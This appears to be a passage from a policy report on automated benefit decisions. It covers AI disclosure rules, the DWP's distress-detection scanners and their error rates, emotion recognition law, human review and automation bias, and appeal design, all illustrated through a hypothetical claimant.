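Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to ensure people are told when they are dealing directly with one, unless it is obvious. This clearly covers a chatbot, but probably not a letter that a model drafts and an agency posts to a claimant. The Act also requires a visible label on some AI-written text, but only text published to inform people about matters of public interest, so that rule doesn't cover a letter to one claimant.

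When the high-risk rules start in December 2027, organisations will also have to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. This duty doesn't cover how the letter is worded. The United Kingdom has no general rule that organisations must say when software wrote a letter.

California has a stricter rule for healthcare. Since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters have had to say so and explain how to reach a person. The rule doesn't cover messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, or messages about appointments or bills. A benefit agency could sensibly copy the rule, because knowing that software wrote a letter is more useful to someone who can also reach a person.

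Judging by the experiments, disclosing that a machine wrote the letter may make it seem slightly less caring. Hiding this carries risks too. Wenger and colleagues describe research in which participants received AI replies, some of them labelled as human. The more participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit the reply, the less empathic they found it. If an agency prints Helen Marsh's name under an apology she has never seen, Denise may ring to thank her and discover the deception, which would be worse than suspecting it.

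The agency can be open about the software and still show Denise where a person was involved:

> Our software wrote this letter. Sam, who spoke to you on 9 April, decided to restart your benefit and checked this letter before we sent it.

Nobody seems to have tested a label like this on a benefit letter. It at least tells Denise that someone listened to her and acted. If Sam never checked the letter, the agency has to take those words out.

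## Detecting distress and passing the case to staff

Sam could restart Denise's benefit on 9 April because she rang and told him what had happened. Other people explain their situation in writing, sometimes halfway through a message about something else. A claimant may ask how to change her bank details and add that she can't see the point of going on. DWP, the UK benefits department, has software that searches online messages for remarks like this, and a second system that searches the post.

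### Urgent messages

Universal Credit claimants write to their case managers through an online journal, which receives about two million messages a month. Specialist staff used to pick out the urgent ones by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Software now searches each message for words and phrases on a list, according to *Urgent Journal Messages*, DWP's official record of the system. Like Allegheny County's family risk score, the software uses logistic regression, with a learned weight for each phrase. If the resulting probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard.

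Suppose "can't go on" has a weight of 4, "no food" has a weight of 3, and every message starts at −5. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the standard one. If *t* is the total, the probability is

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

A message with both phrases has a total of 2 and a probability of 88 percent. "Can't go on" alone gives 27 percent, and "no food" alone gives 12 percent. With a threshold of 20 percent, the software flags the first two messages and leaves the claimant who wrote only "no food" in the ordinary queue.

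In 2024 the real system had a precision of 15.3 percent and a recall of 79.7 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, and recall is the share of urgent messages that the software flags. The record doesn't say how many of the two million messages are urgent. In the training data it was about 1 percent, or 53,635 urgent messages to 5.35 million others. If the same share applies to a month's messages:

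- 2,000,000 × 0.01 = 20,000 are urgent;
- 20,000 × 0.797 = 15,940 of those get a flag, and 4,060 don't;
- 15,940 ÷ 0.153 ≈ 104,000 messages get a flag, so about 88,000 flags are false.

The 1 percent is an assumption and may be too high, because the department used only a sample of the non-urgent messages. If the true share is 0.5 percent, and precision and recall stay the same, all the results halve.

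A case manager who opens 100 flagged messages will find about 15 urgent ones, whereas 100 messages picked at random would contain only one. DWP says it expects low precision when urgent messages are so rare. Medical research has the same difficulty. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a review of 53 studies, found that between 6 and 17 percent of the people whom models flagged went on to harm themselves or die by suicide. In a population where few people do, that share would be about one in a thousand. Those models had the harder task of predicting what someone would do later. A message may state the danger outright, so a current language model could probably detect it better than a list of phrases. DWP has considered using one but doesn't yet.

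### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more urgent messages and produces more false flags. The middle row of this table uses DWP's figures. The other two rows use assumed figures of 60 percent recall with 30 percent precision, and 95 percent recall with 5 percent precision. Staff spend five minutes on each flag.

| Threshold | Urgent messages flagged | Urgent messages missed | False flags | Staff hours a month |
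|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 12,000 | 8,000 | 28,000 | 3,300 |
| As in 2024 | 15,940 | 4,060 | 88,000 | 8,700 |
| Lower | 19,000 | 1,000 | 361,000 | 31,700 |

Moving from the higher threshold to the 2024 one takes less than an hour and a half for each extra urgent message, while moving to the lower one takes seven and a half hours. At the lower threshold, nearly a fifth of all messages would appear in red, and case managers would probably stop paying attention to the colour.

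The workload also depends on how often a model flags the same people. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model for people receiving opioid treatment in New South Wales. It would flag about 5,160 of 28,000 patients each month, but only about 450 of them would be people it hadn't flagged the month before. An agency's staff could have a full conversation with those 450 and check on the others more briefly.

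The system misses some urgent messages at every setting, so DWP still has a case manager read every message. PublicTechnology reports that the flag changes only which messages staff read first. If staff read only the flagged messages, about 4,060 urgent messages a month would go unanswered.

This safeguard depends on having enough staff. Black Triangle Campaign quotes an earlier DWP review of a case in which a claimant got no reply to journal messages asking for support. Disability News Service's *Union report exposes how staffing crisis at DWP is harming ‘vulnerable’ claimants* (2026) describes understaffing that leads to poor support and inappropriate sanctions (benefit cuts for breaking a condition of the claim). An urgent message that the software misses waits as long as the ordinary queue takes, for example five working days.

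### Letters

The second system processes "whitemail", DWP's term for post that isn't one of its own forms. About 25,000 documents arrive each day. According to DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, software converts each scan into text, including handwriting, and removes personal details. BART, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, then checks the text for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse or financial hardship.

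The software turns each theme into a statement, such as "This letter is about financial hardship", and the BART model estimates whether the letter implies it, so the model doesn't need past letters that staff have labelled. Letters that pass a set level of confidence go on a daily list that leaves out names. Staff use the document number to find the original, read it and decide whether to act.

In development, the team tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. It made no errors, but this is very weak evidence, because a model that misses 18 percent of letters on a theme still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 15. Synthetic letters also tend to state the problem clearly, whereas a real letter might not mention an eviction until the third page.

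Staff checked the results every day after launch, and DWP says precision improved as they adjusted the settings. It gives no figures for precision or recall. To measure recall, staff would have to read a large sample of unflagged letters. In the journal example, they would read about 470 unflagged messages to find one urgent one. Since case managers read all the messages anyway, the agency can measure misses with less work by counting how often case managers add a flag themselves.

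### What a text scanner misses

A phrase list can't match a word that isn't on it, and DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling is a risk. Its preparation of the training data may have added to that risk. The team removed very rare words, which would include most misspellings, and emojis, which some people use instead of saying how they feel. It also removed "stop words", common words that supposedly carry little information. Standard lists of these often include "not", and without it "I am not safe" looks much like "I am safe".

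Language causes a similar problem. Staff have to use Welsh when contacting people who prefer it, but DWP publishes no separate accuracy figures for messages in Welsh or any other language. An agency should test the software in each language its claimants write in, and send messages it can't read to someone who can.

Understatement is harder to fix because it also affects the accuracy figures. The specialist staff who labelled the training messages looked only at those containing certain keywords, so a message such as "I won't be needing Friday's appointment, thanks for everything" could have gone into the data as non-urgent. If the 2024 figures were calculated from similar labels, true recall may be lower than reported. For example, if the keywords covered only 80 percent of urgent messages, there would be 25,000 urgent messages a month instead of 20,000. If the software flagged none of the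 extra 5,000, its recall would be 64 percent.

Neither system would have detected Denise's distress, because she sent nothing between 3 March and 9 April. DWP's *Learning and improving from serious cases 2023/24* includes people in similar positions. It summarises 87 internal reviews, which DWP conducts when, for example, someone has died or suffered serious harm and its actions may have contributed. One disability benefit claimant couldn't tell the department that they were detained in hospital. In another case, staff didn't consider a welfare check or a home visit during periods when they heard nothing.

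Software can detect when someone hasn't replied without guessing their emotions. Each morning it could list the people who will lose a payment because they haven't replied, with those who have always replied before at the top. Denise had returned every form for eight years, so she would have been near the top on 1 April.

Some claimants can't send messages for a scanner to check. Those who manage their claim by phone have no access to the online journal, according to DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*. Others have an account but can't use it, like the woman in Amnesty's research who couldn't open her letters. In late November 2026 a cyberattack cut off online access for everybody. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) reported on 1 December that DWP's online benefit services were still down, although payments continued. An agency that relies on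 a message scanner also needs a phone line it can staff when online messaging is down.

### Listening to voices

Phone calls leave no text to search unless software transcribes them, so some companies analyse how callers sound. Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls, and each night software searched the recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and staff chose whom to ring back. The cutoff therefore depended on how many calls staff had time to make, so even a very upset customer might not get a call if enough others ranked higher.

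The bank didn't tell customers about this or give them a way to object. Hungary's data protection authority fined it about €650,000 and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions, according to EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The bank's own assessment had found a high risk to people's rights but did nothing effective to reduce it. The summary gives no accuracy figures for the software, and the fine is the only measured result, so the case can't show whether the calls helped anyone.

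There are good reasons to doubt such guesses. The EU's AI Act refers to the weak scientific basis for inferring emotions from faces and voices, and to methods that are unreliable, unspecific and hard to apply across different people and situations. A raised voice may mean anger, a bad line or a deaf relative in the room. Software might mistake the shortness of breath caused by Denise's lung disease for panic, while someone in serious danger may speak in a flat voice.

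Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, in workplaces and education. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban is based largely on the imbalance of power in those places. The narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons don't cover monitoring stress or burnout. European data protection authorities had wanted a much wider ban, with exceptions for uses such as health.

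A benefit office has a lot of power over claimants too, but the ban doesn't protect them. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of a call centre, which may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, though the ban doesn't stop it tracking its customers' emotions. Both voices are on the same recording, so the call centre has to make sure the software doesn't track the employee's emotions as well.

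Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk, and the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027. Organisations must already tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The Act doesn't count software that reads only text as emotion recognition, so its rules on emotion recognition don't cover either DWP system. The law therefore regulates a guess based on Denise's breathing more strictly than one based on her letter about her overdraft. The difference makes some sense because her words are better evidence, but software can misread a letter too.

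### Asking the person

The agency could also ask people directly on its forms and message page: "Would you like someone to ring you today? You don't have to say why." The person then decides whether to reveal anything, and spelling doesn't matter. The question also reaches people who play down their problems but will accept a call.

Some people will be too ashamed to tick the box, and others will tick it to jump the queue. The agency can measure the second problem by recording how many of the calls concern something urgent. If more than 15 in 100 do, the question has higher precision than DWP's phrase list. It will still miss people who mention suicide but leave the box blank, so the agency also needs to scan or read the messages. The case for analysing voices is much weaker, since staff are already on the phone and can ask.

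### What happens after a flag

A red mark on a dashboard helps nobody until someone acts on it. DWP staff follow a Six Point Plan when a claimant mentions suicide or self-harm, including in the journal or a letter. In the 2024 version, DWP's *Suicide or self-harm*, they must:

1. take the statement seriously and stay calm;
2. bring in a colleague, who can listen and take notes;
3. ask where the person is, who is with them, and what they have done or plan to do;
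4. direct them to health services and local support if the danger isn't immediate;
5. ring the emergency services if it is;
6. record what happened and review it with a manager.

Staff can ring the emergency services without the person's consent, but should tell the person they are doing so, because an unexpected police visit could cause more distress. If nobody answers the phone, the case manager records the attempts and asks a team leader for advice, who may suggest a home visit or contacting the local authority. Under the plan, staff should also look after themselves, and practise the plan through role play at least twice a year.

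The plan is clear about what to say but sets no time limit for the first attempt to reach someone who has written. DWP has since updated the plan, and *Updated Universal Credit Guidance* (Timms, 2025) lists a fifteenth version. The missing time limit matters because claimants can write at any hour but get replies only in office hours. Software may flag a message sent at six on a Friday evening within seconds, but if the office reopens at nine on Monday, the message waits 63 hours. One of the serious-case reviews found that nothing told claimants about this delay. DWP then asked for work on an automatic reply to messages containing trigger words. That reply would reach only people whose words matched the list, so showing everyone an out-of-hours crisis number beside the message box would be safer.

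Staff have also sometimes failed to follow the plan. In two of the cases DWP reviewed, claimants wrote that they were suicidal or threatened to harm themselves, and staff didn't take the required action. The reviews cover only cases that had gone badly wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. But McFadden (2025), the minister in charge of the department, told Parliament that awareness, skills and accountability varied among its staff. He announced more training and a standard approach called "Recognise, Respond and Report", and said the department was open to a legal duty to refer people at risk.

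An agency like Denise's could write its handover rules as a table, with a time limit for each sign of trouble:

| Sign | Who acts | First attempt at contact | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Whoever sees it first rings the emergency services | At once | It continues |
| Thoughts of suicide or self-harm | A trained caseworker, with a colleague | Within an hour of opening, or of the message | It continues until a manager has read the case |
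| No money for food or rent | A caseworker who can release a payment | The same day | Part payment that day if the rules allow |
| Silence from someone who usually replies | A caseworker | Before the payment stops | It continues until staff have tried at least two ways to reach the person |

These time limits are suggestions, and an agency should promise only what its staff can do. If a flag is still unanswered when its time limit runs out, for example because the caseworker is on leave, it should move to a named colleague. Only a person who has tried to make contact should be able to close it.

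The serious-case reviews suggest two more rules. In one case, a claimant had to be available when a specialist team rang or the process started again, so staff should agree a time for the call and try again if the claimant misses it. In another, a vulnerable claimant moved and their details were not passed to the next office. The first caseworker should speak to the new one and stay responsible until that person accepts the case. Joint claims need particular care because each partner can read the other's messages. If a woman reports abuse in the journal, a sympathetic reply there could put her in danger, so staff have to find a safe way to reach her.

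### Pausing enforcement

While a caseworker is trying to ring Denise, the payment software may still stop her payments. In one of the suicide cases above, someone sanctioned the claimant without considering their mental health. Other reviews found that staff had stopped or suspended payments without checking for vulnerability. DWP has since added such checks to its guidance, but they work only if staff remember to do them.

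It would be safer if a flag stopped the software from ending a payment, imposing a sanction or collecting a debt until a caseworker has cleared it. If Denise's £420 covers four weeks, a three-day pause costs the agency £45. If 85 out of 100 pauses were unnecessary, those 85 would cost at most £3,825. Some people may learn which words trigger a pause, but they would gain only a three-day delay and a phone call.

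The pause can't help anyone the scanner misses, so the agency still needs to try to contact every person whose payment is about to stop. It should also track how often each of its own actions comes before a flag. Benefits and Work's *DWP privately admits phone delays may be driving rise in risk* quotes a department document saying staff were using the Six Point Plan more often on phone calls, possibly because of delays. If flags double after the agency sends a particular letter, it should rewrite that letter before buying a better scanner.

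### Keeping the flag out of the decision

DWP says the letter scanner doesn't affect whether people get a benefit or how much they get. This is a sensible rule, because people would stop mentioning depression if they thought it might hurt their claim, and because a flag with 15 percent precision is very poor evidence about any one person.

But the facts in the message may matter a lot. If Denise writes that she has been in hospital since 19 March, whoever decides about her late form needs to know. The claimant who was sanctioned without regard to their mental health suffered because that information didn't reach the decision-maker. The agency should therefore keep the score from the decision-maker but pass on the person's own words where relevant, asking the person first if possible. Staff also shouldn't treat the lack of a flag as a sign that someone is coping.

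### Privacy, consent and profiling

A message scanner reads everything people write, including details about their health, children and relationships. DWP replies that the journal software looks only at the text of each message, not the rest of the person's file, and that the department restricts access to the data. It says that whether to include sensitive information in a message is "the prerogative of the claimant". This is a weak answer, because claimants often have to describe their health to get the right benefit. Using less context protects privacy, but the department admits that it also makes the software less accurate.

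According to The Independent, an internal DWP assessment said that people whose letters the department scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Asking for consent first would exclude many of the people the system is meant to find, since somebody in crisis is unlikely to fill in a consent form. That doesn't justify keeping the scanner secret, though. The department has published an official record of it, but hardly any claimants will read that.

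Campaigners' broadest worry is profiling, because a tool that finds people who need help could also pick out people to investigate. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) describes a separate model that selects claims for staff to review. DWP says staff will make all decisions. A campaigner quoted by Computer Weekly wants the department to stop using any model with unexplained disparities between groups and to be more open about how its tools work. The published records don't connect the distress flags to fraud checks, but claimants can't confirm that the two are separate.

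An agency can make the separation easier to trust by deleting old flags, blocking fraud teams from seeing them and letting an outside auditor inspect the access log. It can then put a notice beside the message box:

> Software checks messages for signs that someone needs urgent help. A caseworker also reads every message. We do not use the software's result to decide your benefit or to choose which claims to investigate.

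Some people may write less openly after reading this. They are entitled to make that choice, and the agency can still ring them.

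## Making human review and appeal effective

Scanners and phone calls won't catch every wrong decision, so some people will have to ask the agency for a review. Suppose Denise asks for one, and her file goes to Ruth, a reviewer with forty files to clear that day. Ruth's screen shows "no form received by 31 March" and a recommendation to confirm the decision. She checks the log, finds no form and confirms the decision, so the human review doesn't help Denise.

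### Why a reviewer may change nothing

Ruth may be showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software and discount evidence that contradicts it. It can lead to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert, and commission errors, in which they follow its bad advice. If Denise's file contained a note about pneumonia and Ruth confirmed the decision anyway, Ruth made a commission error.

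The bias gets worse when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. In many offices, confirming a decision takes one click, while overturning it takes a written justification and a manager's signature. The signature discourages corrections, though managers may think of it as quality control. The agency could ask Ruth for two sentences of reasons whichever way she decides.

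Ruth also has only about eleven minutes for each file, with forty to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If she spends half an hour on each of five difficult ones, she has less than nine minutes for each of the others. That isn't long enough to ring Denise and find out about the hospital, so Ruth would have only the record the software had.

Other reviewers know enough to disagree but can't do so safely. NaviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, managed nursing home care and used an algorithm to predict how long each patient would need to stay. *Denied by AI*, a series by the health news outlet STAT, found that managers pressed staff to follow these predictions almost exactly or face dismissal. The overall target was to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, which is less than five hours for an average stay of 20 days. The company told the reporters, Ross and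 Herman, that it used the tool as a guide and not to make coverage decisions, but such a narrow target leaves very little room for a nurse's opinion.

Even without a target, Ruth may worry about blame. If she wrongly restarts a payment, the overpayment is recorded under her name, but if she wrongly confirms a decision, her manager sees only that she agreed with the software. Agreeing could therefore be safer for her even when she thinks the software is probably wrong. To change this, managers would have to check a sample of her confirmations as carefully as they check her reversals.

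### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasised that staff have discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

One problem with relying on human review is that people are bad at it. Police in London, for example, thought facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges overruled risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the software had recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduced automation bias without removing it, and explanations sometimes made people trust wrong advice more.

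The other flaw is that a person's approval makes a bad system look safe. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the leaders who chose to use the system were more responsible than the officers.

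Green also finds a contradiction in how courts defend oversight. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is worth using only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and if it does, the judge's independence is a weaker protection than the court suggested.

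Green would keep people in these decisions, but an agency would have to show before launch that its staff can do the checking it plans to rely on. It would publish the evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body. If the software ignores something important, the agency should add it or stop using the software, instead of hoping that staff will compensate. Denise's agency would therefore have to justify a rule that ignores hospital stays, and couldn't cite Ruth as the justification.

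Defenders of oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four things a reviewer needs: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. The call handler who first spoke to Denise had no power to change the outcome. Ruth has that power but lacks the facts, and her targets give her a reason not to look for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that several people or organisations can share the oversight, so it needn't depend on one tired reviewer.

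Green could accept most of this, because Green allows that better design might improve oversight. The four conditions would also make a good checklist for the evidence Green wants from agencies. But they don't answer the complaint about legitimacy, because an agency could meet all four and still use its good reviewers to defend a rule it should have dropped.

### What happened when staff could check the software

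The best evidence that staff can catch mistakes comes from a fault in Allegheny County's family risk score. After the county introduced the score in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so call screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

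The screeners could compare the score with what the caller had said and with the family's records. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study is weaker evidence of how staff would cope with a badly broken system. The corrected score was only a prediction, so a screener who agreed with it could still have made the wrong decision about a child.

*Better Together* (2025) avoids that last problem. It describes a randomised trial in which hundreds of child protection professionals used an algorithm in real cases, and it measures harm with outside data on children's health. It reports new evidence that well-targeted investigations reduce maltreatment, which is a much better reason to give staff a score than the fact that they usually agree with it.

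Results with language models are mixed. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave difficult multiple-choice questions to caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Some caseworkers saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance.

| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 49% |
| The most accurate chatbots alone | 96–100% |
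| Caseworkers who saw those chatbots' suggestions | About 76% |

Caseworkers did much better with the chatbot's help, but their answers were still less accurate than the chatbot's own. They must have disregarded at least a fifth of its correct suggestions, and they also followed some wrong ones. On the questions caseworkers found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. For example, if 90 out of 100 caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, only about 30 would do so after seeing a wrong suggestion.

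This is what Green would predict. However, a multiple-choice question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a caseworker with a real claimant can ring her and learn something the chatbot doesn't know, as the Allegheny screeners could from the caller.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a claim, which is close to what happened to Denise. Reviewers checked whether the paperwork met each legal requirement, with or without an AI assistant that cited the passages behind its answers. With the assistant, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average and took 24 to 34 percent less time, depending on the requirement. In one category of major errors, correct rejections rose by 33 percentage points.

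The citations probably helped because a reviewer could check an answer by opening the right page. Ruth's screen could similarly link "no form received" to the log entry and to any message in which Denise said why. But Ruth could only use these links to find what is already in the file.

### How the reviewer's role affects perceived fairness

Denise can't see how carefully Ruth works, so she may judge the process by how the agency describes Ruth's role. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied this using a system Amsterdam had planned for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 others a written scenario. In one version, AI judged the property and the city sent a warning based on the result. In the other, AI flagged the property and a civil servant used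 their own judgement to decide whether to send the warning.

Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (sticking to acceptable principles). The version with the civil servant scored higher than the AI alone on all three, but its average benevolence rating was still negative, at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3. The AI alone averaged −1.68.

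People also rated the version with the civil servant as fairer, apparently because they saw the decision-maker as more able and principled. Each extra point for integrity was associated with a fairness rating 0.63 points higher, and each extra point for ability with a rating 0.42 points higher. Benevolence made no clear difference after accounting for the other two. An agency that wants people to trust its reviewers might therefore do better to show that they are competent and follow fair rules than to describe them as caring.

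Most earlier experiments had found that adding a person made little difference to perceived fairness. The person in those experiments usually supervised the software, for example by checking low-confidence results. Yurrita and colleagues think people may value a human who makes the decision more than one who monitors it. That is plausible, but they also measured people's views differently from the earlier researchers and didn't compare the two roles in one experiment.

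The participants were also reacting to a description. An agency might well get the same ratings if it told people that "an experienced officer considers every case" but gave that officer a recommendation and eleven minutes to review each one.

### What appeal figures show

A good reviewer can't help people who never ask for a review. Some of the most complete figures on how many people ask come from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover more than half of the people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, and often require a doctor to get approval before providing care. Software and staff both take part in the approval decisions, and the figures don't distinguish between the two.

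Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them, wholly or partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

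It is tempting to conclude that four-fifths of all denials were wrong. Take 1,000 denials:

- 115 lead to an appeal, and insurers reverse 93 of those;
- 885 don't lead to an appeal;
- if those 885 were wrong as often as the others, another 714 would be wrong;
- if people appealed every wrong denial, none of the 885 would be.

So even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the error rate could be from 9 to 81 percent. The true figure is probably well below 81, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. It could also be below 9, because some reversals happen when a doctor sends a document missing from the original request.

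Insurers may also grant appeals for reasons of their own. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) explains that being overruled by this reviewer hurts the insurer's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals could deny requests freely and then pay whenever someone appeals. KFF's figures for care after a hospital stay, which come from government inspectors, show how much the success rate of appeals can vary. The last column is the product of the two before it.

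| Care requested | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeals of nursing facility denials were more than twice as likely to succeed as other appeals, but insurers reversed only a slightly higher share of all nursing facility denials than of other denials. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* concludes that some patients must have been denied care they needed, and raises concerns about the denials nobody appealed. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the appealed denials that naviHealth had issued.

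Figures for 2025 give some evidence that outside review matters. Large insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in privately managed Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Only Medicare Advantage sends every rejected appeal to an independent reviewer. But the programmes differ in other ways, and insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received.

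To find the error rate, someone has to check denials whether or not anyone appealed them. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019 and estimated that 13 percent of denied requests met Medicare's rules. If that rate still applied in 2024, about 533,000 of the 4.1 million denials were wrong, while insurers reversed only about 380,000 on appeal. Even if every reversal corrected a real mistake, about 150,000 wrong denials would remain. The rate may have changed since 2019, and an estimate based on 250 denials could easily be off by a few percentage points.

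### What people need in order to object

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) cites a survey of 519 social media users about posts that platforms had removed. Of these users, 245 hadn't appealed, and some said they didn't know how or didn't expect a reply. Denise has more at stake than a deleted post, but she could easily give up for the same reasons.

In 2024 Naveena Karusala and colleagues studied how people challenge refusals in two public services: land ownership in rural South India and affordable housing in the urban northeastern United States. Neither service relied on algorithms yet, and the researchers wanted to learn from them before that changed. People depended heavily on social workers, lawyers and charities to understand their rights and get through the process, according to Harvard's engineering school, where Karusala worked. In public health, this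 kind of support is called accompaniment.

The researchers recommend that a system should connect applicants with such helpers without applicants having to ask, and that the helpers should know how the system reaches decisions. They also suggest preventing some refusals. If a background check shows that a housing applicant is a borderline case, the software should request more information or bring in a person. Karusala thinks computer scientists have focused too much on explanations, which alone don't do enough for someone who has lost a service.

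*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) supports both sides of that argument. In an experiment about loans, explanations and a way to appeal each made the process seem fairer. But in interviews, people's ability to challenge a decision depended on the staff and outside helpers they dealt with. Denise's most useful helper may be her sister. The agency could let Denise name her once, so that her sister doesn't have to prove she has permission every time she rings.

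### An appeal Denise could use

Lyons and colleagues suggest borrowing from administrative law, the rules that let people challenge government decisions. In Australia, good practice is to warn people of a likely refusal and let them respond. After the decision, they can ask for a statement of the facts, evidence and reasons, and then seek a review inside the agency and usually another outside it. A benefit agency can build on these steps, but someone who has just left hospital must be able to use each one.

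Denise shouldn't have to use the word "review" to get one. When she rings on 9 April and says, "You've stopped my money and I was in hospital", she has plainly said that something is wrong. The call handler should record this as a request for a review, with the date, and read it back to her. Anyone who doesn't want a review can withdraw the request. To check that this is happening, a manager can listen to fifty calls about stopped payments and count how many objections became reviews.

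The agency should then keep paying her until it decides. Her £420 covers four weeks, so a 14-day review costs £210. Suppose 100 people in her position ask for a review and 60 of them win. Paying everyone costs the agency £8,400 for the 40 who lose. Paying nobody withholds a total of £12,600 from the 60 who win, possibly when their rent is due. Some people who expect to lose will ask for a review to get another fortnight's money. The agency also has to say at the start whether people who lose must repay it, because fear of debt could deter someone with a good case. Asking only people who lied to repay would be fairest. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so the agency would have to decide those reviews faster or offer part of the money in advance.

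Ruth must be able to accept new evidence, which the rules for South Africa's relief grant didn't allow. She should also tell Denise what evidence would help. A discharge letter would confirm the dates, but if the hospital takes three weeks to send one, Ruth should be able to rely on a phone call to the ward or on what Denise's sister says.

Ruth should see Denise's account and records before she sees the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to reach a preliminary decision first. Ruth could write down what she would decide, read the software's reason, and then confirm or change her answer. She will still know that Denise was refused, because Denise is appealing. The agency could mix some unmarked approved cases into Ruth's files so that she stops expecting a refusal. If one file in five is an approved case, reviewing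 them will take about a fifth of her time, but she may also find some payments the agency shouldn't be making.

The agency needs a deadline too. Most appeal systems set strict deadlines for claimants but only vague ones for the agency. If payments stop during a review, Denise's agency saves £15 for every day of delay. If they continue, it pays out £15 a day until the review ends, which gives managers a reason to give Ruth enough time and colleagues. If there is no decision after 14 days, the case should go to Helen Marsh, who runs the team, and the payments should continue.

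The reply has to deal with what Denise said:

> We should not have stopped your benefit. You told us you were in hospital from 19 March to 9 April, and the ward confirmed this by phone. We accept that as a good reason for a late form. Your payments will continue, and you have until 7 May to send the form. Ruth Bell in the Reviews Team made this decision.

If Ruth decides against Denise, the reply should say which of her points Ruth accepted, which she rejected, and why. The agency could also copy Medicare Advantage and send every unsuccessful review to the independent tribunal unless the person says no. That would increase the tribunal's workload, but people who are too ill or discouraged to start a second appeal would still get one. It would also give the agency a reason to examine each case properly the first time.

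Finally, someone has to correct the rule as well as the individual decision. Suppose the software stopped 1,000 payments because of missing forms. Forty people ask for a review, and twelve of them win because they were in hospital. If only 5 percent of the other 960 were also in hospital, that is another 48 people. The agency should ask all 960 whether they were in hospital. The department behind Robodebt instead kept using its method after tribunals ruled against it.

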